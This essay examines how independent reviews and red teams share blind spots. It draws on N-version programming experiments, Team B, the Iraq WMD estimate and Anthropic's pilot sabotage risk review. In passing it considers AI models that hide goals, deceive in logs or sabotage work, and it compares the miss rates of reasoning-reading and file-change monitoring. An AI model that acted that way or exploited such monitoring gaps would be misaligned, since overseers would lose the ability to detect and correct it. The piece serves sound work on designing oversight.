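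Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program to decide whether radar reflections came from a threat that justified launching an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million random cases and compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

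Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, and in two of those cases eight programs failed together.

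Working at different universities didn't prevent shared faults. In a preliminary analysis, all of them appeared in programs from both universities. About half of the faults found involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson attributed such faults to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and computer arithmetic, not to the specification. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave similar answers.

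The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees. The researchers warned that the result might not extend to other programs. However, the version written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions.

AI coding systems produce the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed the screening had 429 joint failures in a million cases, compared with 115 expected. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Among pairs of faulty programs written with different coding tools, 55% failed on exactly the same cases,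 compared with 65% of pairs written with the same tool.

### Why imperfect separation can still help

Many people cited Knight and Leveson's result as a reason not to use several versions of a program. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, reply that this reading is incomplete, because groups of three programs were still about ten times more reliable on average than single programs. Knight and Leveson's published counts allow a more exact comparison.

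| Arrangement | Average failures per million if independent | Average failures per million observed |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| At least two of three programs fail | 1.1 | 37 |
| Both of two programs fail | 0.4 | 13 |

Shared faults made a group of three programs more than 30 times less reliable than it would have been if the programs had failed independently, but the group was still 19 times more reliable than one program. The benefit is often smaller. Groups of three AI-written programs failed 131 times per million on average, compared with 387 for single programs. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a NASA experiment in which groups of three failed about a quarter as often as single programs. *N-version design versus one good version* (Hatton, 1997) nevertheless concludes that several versions are worth having when failure is expensive.

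These averages don't guarantee that a particular red team will help. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three programs were considerably less reliable than some single programs. They add that the evidence doesn't show whether developers could have achieved the same reliability more cheaply by improving one version.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to a red team that can stop a release. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals and switched the lights to red whenever the programs disagreed. With two of Knight and Leveson's programs, this rule would let through at most 13 joint failures per million on average, compared with 37 for a majority vote among three. The system would also stop about 1,380 times per million when only one program had failed. A laboratory that investigates every disagreement instead of putting it to a vote follows the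 same rule.

Deliberately giving teams different methods can help more than keeping them apart. Littlewood and colleagues describe a model by Littlewood and Miller (1989), in which teams work independently but each method has its own hard cases. Applied to two reviewers, A and B, it gives

chance that both miss a problem = (A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance of their miss rates

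The covariance is positive when A and B tend to find the same cases hard, and negative when cases that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. If A and B use the same method, it can't be negative.

Suppose two types of problem are equally common. Reading a model's written reasoning misses 10% of the first type and 50% of the second, while checking its changes to files misses 50% of the first and 10% of the second. Either method then misses 30% of all problems. If two people's misses are independent within each type, two people who read the reasoning would both miss 13% of the problems. If one of them checked the files instead, they would both miss only 5%, which is less than the 9% expected if their errors were uncorrelated across all problems.

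Not every difference in method has this effect. Bishop found that the choice of programming language had little to do with whether programs shared faults. In most of the early experiments, the main cause of shared faults was the specification the programs had in common. In one, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote software for a nuclear reactor's safety system, and all the remaining faults came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. A red team that accepts the laboratory's question, such as whether the logs contain deception, may likewise miss a danger that the question leaves out.

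Too much separation between teams can make shared errors harder to find. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 aircraft because separate development would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. As a compromise, teams in later experiments reported problems with the specification to a coordinator, who sent corrections to everyone. A red team could similarly report a badly worded question without revealing its verdict.

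### Team B

Intelligence agencies have used competing teams on questions that resemble the search for a model's hidden goals. In both cases, an adversary may be hiding the truth, and analysts may not learn for years whether they were right.

In 1976, an advisory board to President Ford believed that official US estimates had understated the progress of Soviet strategic weapons. It arranged for outside experts, known as Team B, to examine the data available to government analysts. Two panels of experts studied technical questions and a third studied Soviet objectives. The experts and the government analysts worked mostly separately until the experts had written their first drafts, and then the two groups met formally three times.

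According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the technical panels contributed constructively, and both sides were willing to concede points. The panel on Soviet objectives was less successful. The committee concluded that its outcome was predetermined because its members represented only one part of the range of expert opinion. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious outsiders.

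Three senators added separate views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose people who disagreed with the official view, since the aim was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading. Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody could judge the quality of the two sides' work without deciding who was right, which the committee had declined to do.

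Moynihan's argument is a good reason to read a one-sided team's arguments, but the team's verdict provides little information. Suppose an official estimate has a 25% chance of being wrong. If a one-sided team would object to 95% of wrong estimates and 90% of right ones, its objection raises that chance only to 26%. An objection from a team that would object to 60% of wrong estimates and 20% of right ones raises it to 50%.

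A competing team can also correct one assumption while introducing another. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), a sympathetic account from an American policy institute, credits Team B with pointing out the danger of mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. But Anne Cahn, who wrote a history of the exercise, noted that Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it had 235.

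### The Iraq weapons estimate

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A presidential inquiry, the WMD Commission, later said the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) traces this partly to a reasonable hypothesis that had become a presumption. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, so analysts expected it to be hiding them again. When Iraq said its aluminium tubes were for rockets, analysts treated this as a cover story, although the tubes matched the dimensions and material of those in rockets Iraq had already declared. Some analysts took evidence against their view as proof of successful concealment. A safety reviewer could make a similar mistake in the other direction by assuming that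 a model is harmless and interpreting each suspicious log as a sign that the model was confused.

Many judgments that seemed separate also depended on the same evidence. Nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons facilities came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission noted that when the president's daily briefing reported on a subject frequently, the reports seemed to confirm one another even when they had the same source. Other countries' intelligence services also believed Iraq had such weapons, so belonging to a different organisation didn't prevent the error.

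According to PBS's *Intelligence failures background report*, the Senate's 2004 inquiry found that intelligence analysts suffered from "group think" and had little encouragement to challenge their assumptions. The Arms Control Association argues that the agencies had become lax about using separate teams with different assumptions. Such a team might have questioned the theory about the tubes. But it could have made the same mistake about the mobile facilities unless it knew about the doubts over Curveball or could investigate him. Similarly, a red team that checks an AI-written summary could repeat the summary's errors unless it has access to the original logs.

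### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A laboratory could also appoint someone to argue against the panel. *After the Butler Report* (Davis and Persbo, 2004), a paper on the British inquiry into the Iraq intelligence, suggests forming subgroups of devil's advocates, who argue against a view whether or not they believe it is wrong.

There is some evidence that a separate red team helps. In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on decision-making, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. The evidence was less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which people also develop a rival plan from opposing assumptions.

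A sincere opponent may be more effective than an assigned one. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared groups containing a real dissenter with groups in which one member was told to play devil's advocate. The other members either knew that the advocate believed the assigned view, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know what the advocate believed. The real dissenter led to better thinking than the advocate did in any of the three cases. In a related experiment, devil's advocates led people to produce more arguments for what they already believed.

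Schwenk's and Nemeth's findings are compatible because Schwenk compared devil's advocacy with no organised criticism, while Nemeth compared it with real disagreement. Nemeth's experiments measured the ideas and solutions people produced, so they don't show that dissent would correct a shared mistake about a model's safety.

A laboratory that recruits sincere dissenters could repeat the mistake made with Team B by choosing people who all doubt the same thing. The Senate committee recommended broadly representative outside panels. For a safety review, this could mean including one person who thinks the tests exaggerate the danger and another who thinks they miss it. Including both makes the team's verdict harder to predict from its membership.

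### How much contact should teams have?

A red team has to share its findings eventually, but early contact could spread a mistake. Kevin Zollman (2007) modelled scientists who choose between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever method currently seems better, sees the results of connected colleagues, and updates their beliefs using Bayes' rule.

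Suppose the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 55%. The new method has about a 26% chance of succeeding four times or fewer in ten trials. If everyone sees unlucky results like these, they may all abandon the new method and never collect the data that would show it is better. In Zollman's model, less connected groups were slower to agree but more likely to settle on the better method, because some members kept testing it.

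David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) found a similar trade-off in simulations of people searching for solutions to a complex problem. Each person copied a better solution if a contact had one and otherwise tried a small change. Well-connected groups improved quickly but tended to settle on the same fairly good solution, while poorly connected groups explored for longer and eventually found better ones.

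Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) ran 256 online trials in which groups of 16 people searched for high-scoring locations on a hidden map. Groups whose networks spread information quickly did better than those with slower networks, even though the researchers had designed the problem to favour slower ones.

Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) then showed that Zollman's result holds for only a small part of his model's parameter range. Limited contact helps when learning is especially difficult because there are few scientists, each round produces little data and the methods differ only slightly. With more data or a larger difference, there is little reason to restrict communication.

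Safety reviews often involve subtle differences and few known answers, so they may belong in that small range. But Zollman's model assumes that the evidence is unbiased and that more trials eventually reveal the truth. Those assumptions don't hold when two teams rely on the same mistaken assistant. These results, along with the experiment in which intermittent contact worked well for groups looking for short routes, favour having the red team write its verdict alone before discussing it with the panel.

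### Anthropic's pilot review

Anthropic tried a form of separate review in 2025, when it assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR reviewed the resulting report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Both groups saw evidence that wasn't in the report, and both published their reviews. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though they questioned some of its arguments and evidence.

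| What could be separate | Internal stress-testing team | METR |
|---|---|---|
| People | Different people from the report's main authors | A different organisation |
| Information | Started from Anthropic's draft and evidence | Started from Anthropic's draft and evidence |
| AI tools | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement |
| Reporting line | Inside Anthropic | Outside Anthropic |
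| Pay | Anthropic employees | Not Anthropic employees |

Anthropic gave the two groups all the text it had removed from the public version and asked them whether removing it was appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). They could therefore catch errors that a reader of the public version couldn't. But both groups started from the same draft, so they could have shared a mistake in how it framed the risks or selected the evidence. This makes their agreement weaker support than agreement between two assessments that started from the raw records.

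The reviewers also worked with the authors through several rounds of revision. This probably improved the report, and Bowman and colleagues say the process led Anthropic to change some of its training practices. But it makes the final agreement harder to interpret, because the authors could adjust the report in response to the reviews. Readers would learn more from the reviewers' first verdicts, written before they discussed the draft with the authors or each other.

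It's plausible that both groups used Claude for the pilot, since Anthropic's safety teams and METR have used it for other work. But there is no confirmation here of what they used, or whether it affected their judgment.

Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by asking future reviewers to state which models they used and for what. It could also ask one group to read a random sample of the original logs, without using AI, before seeing the draft.
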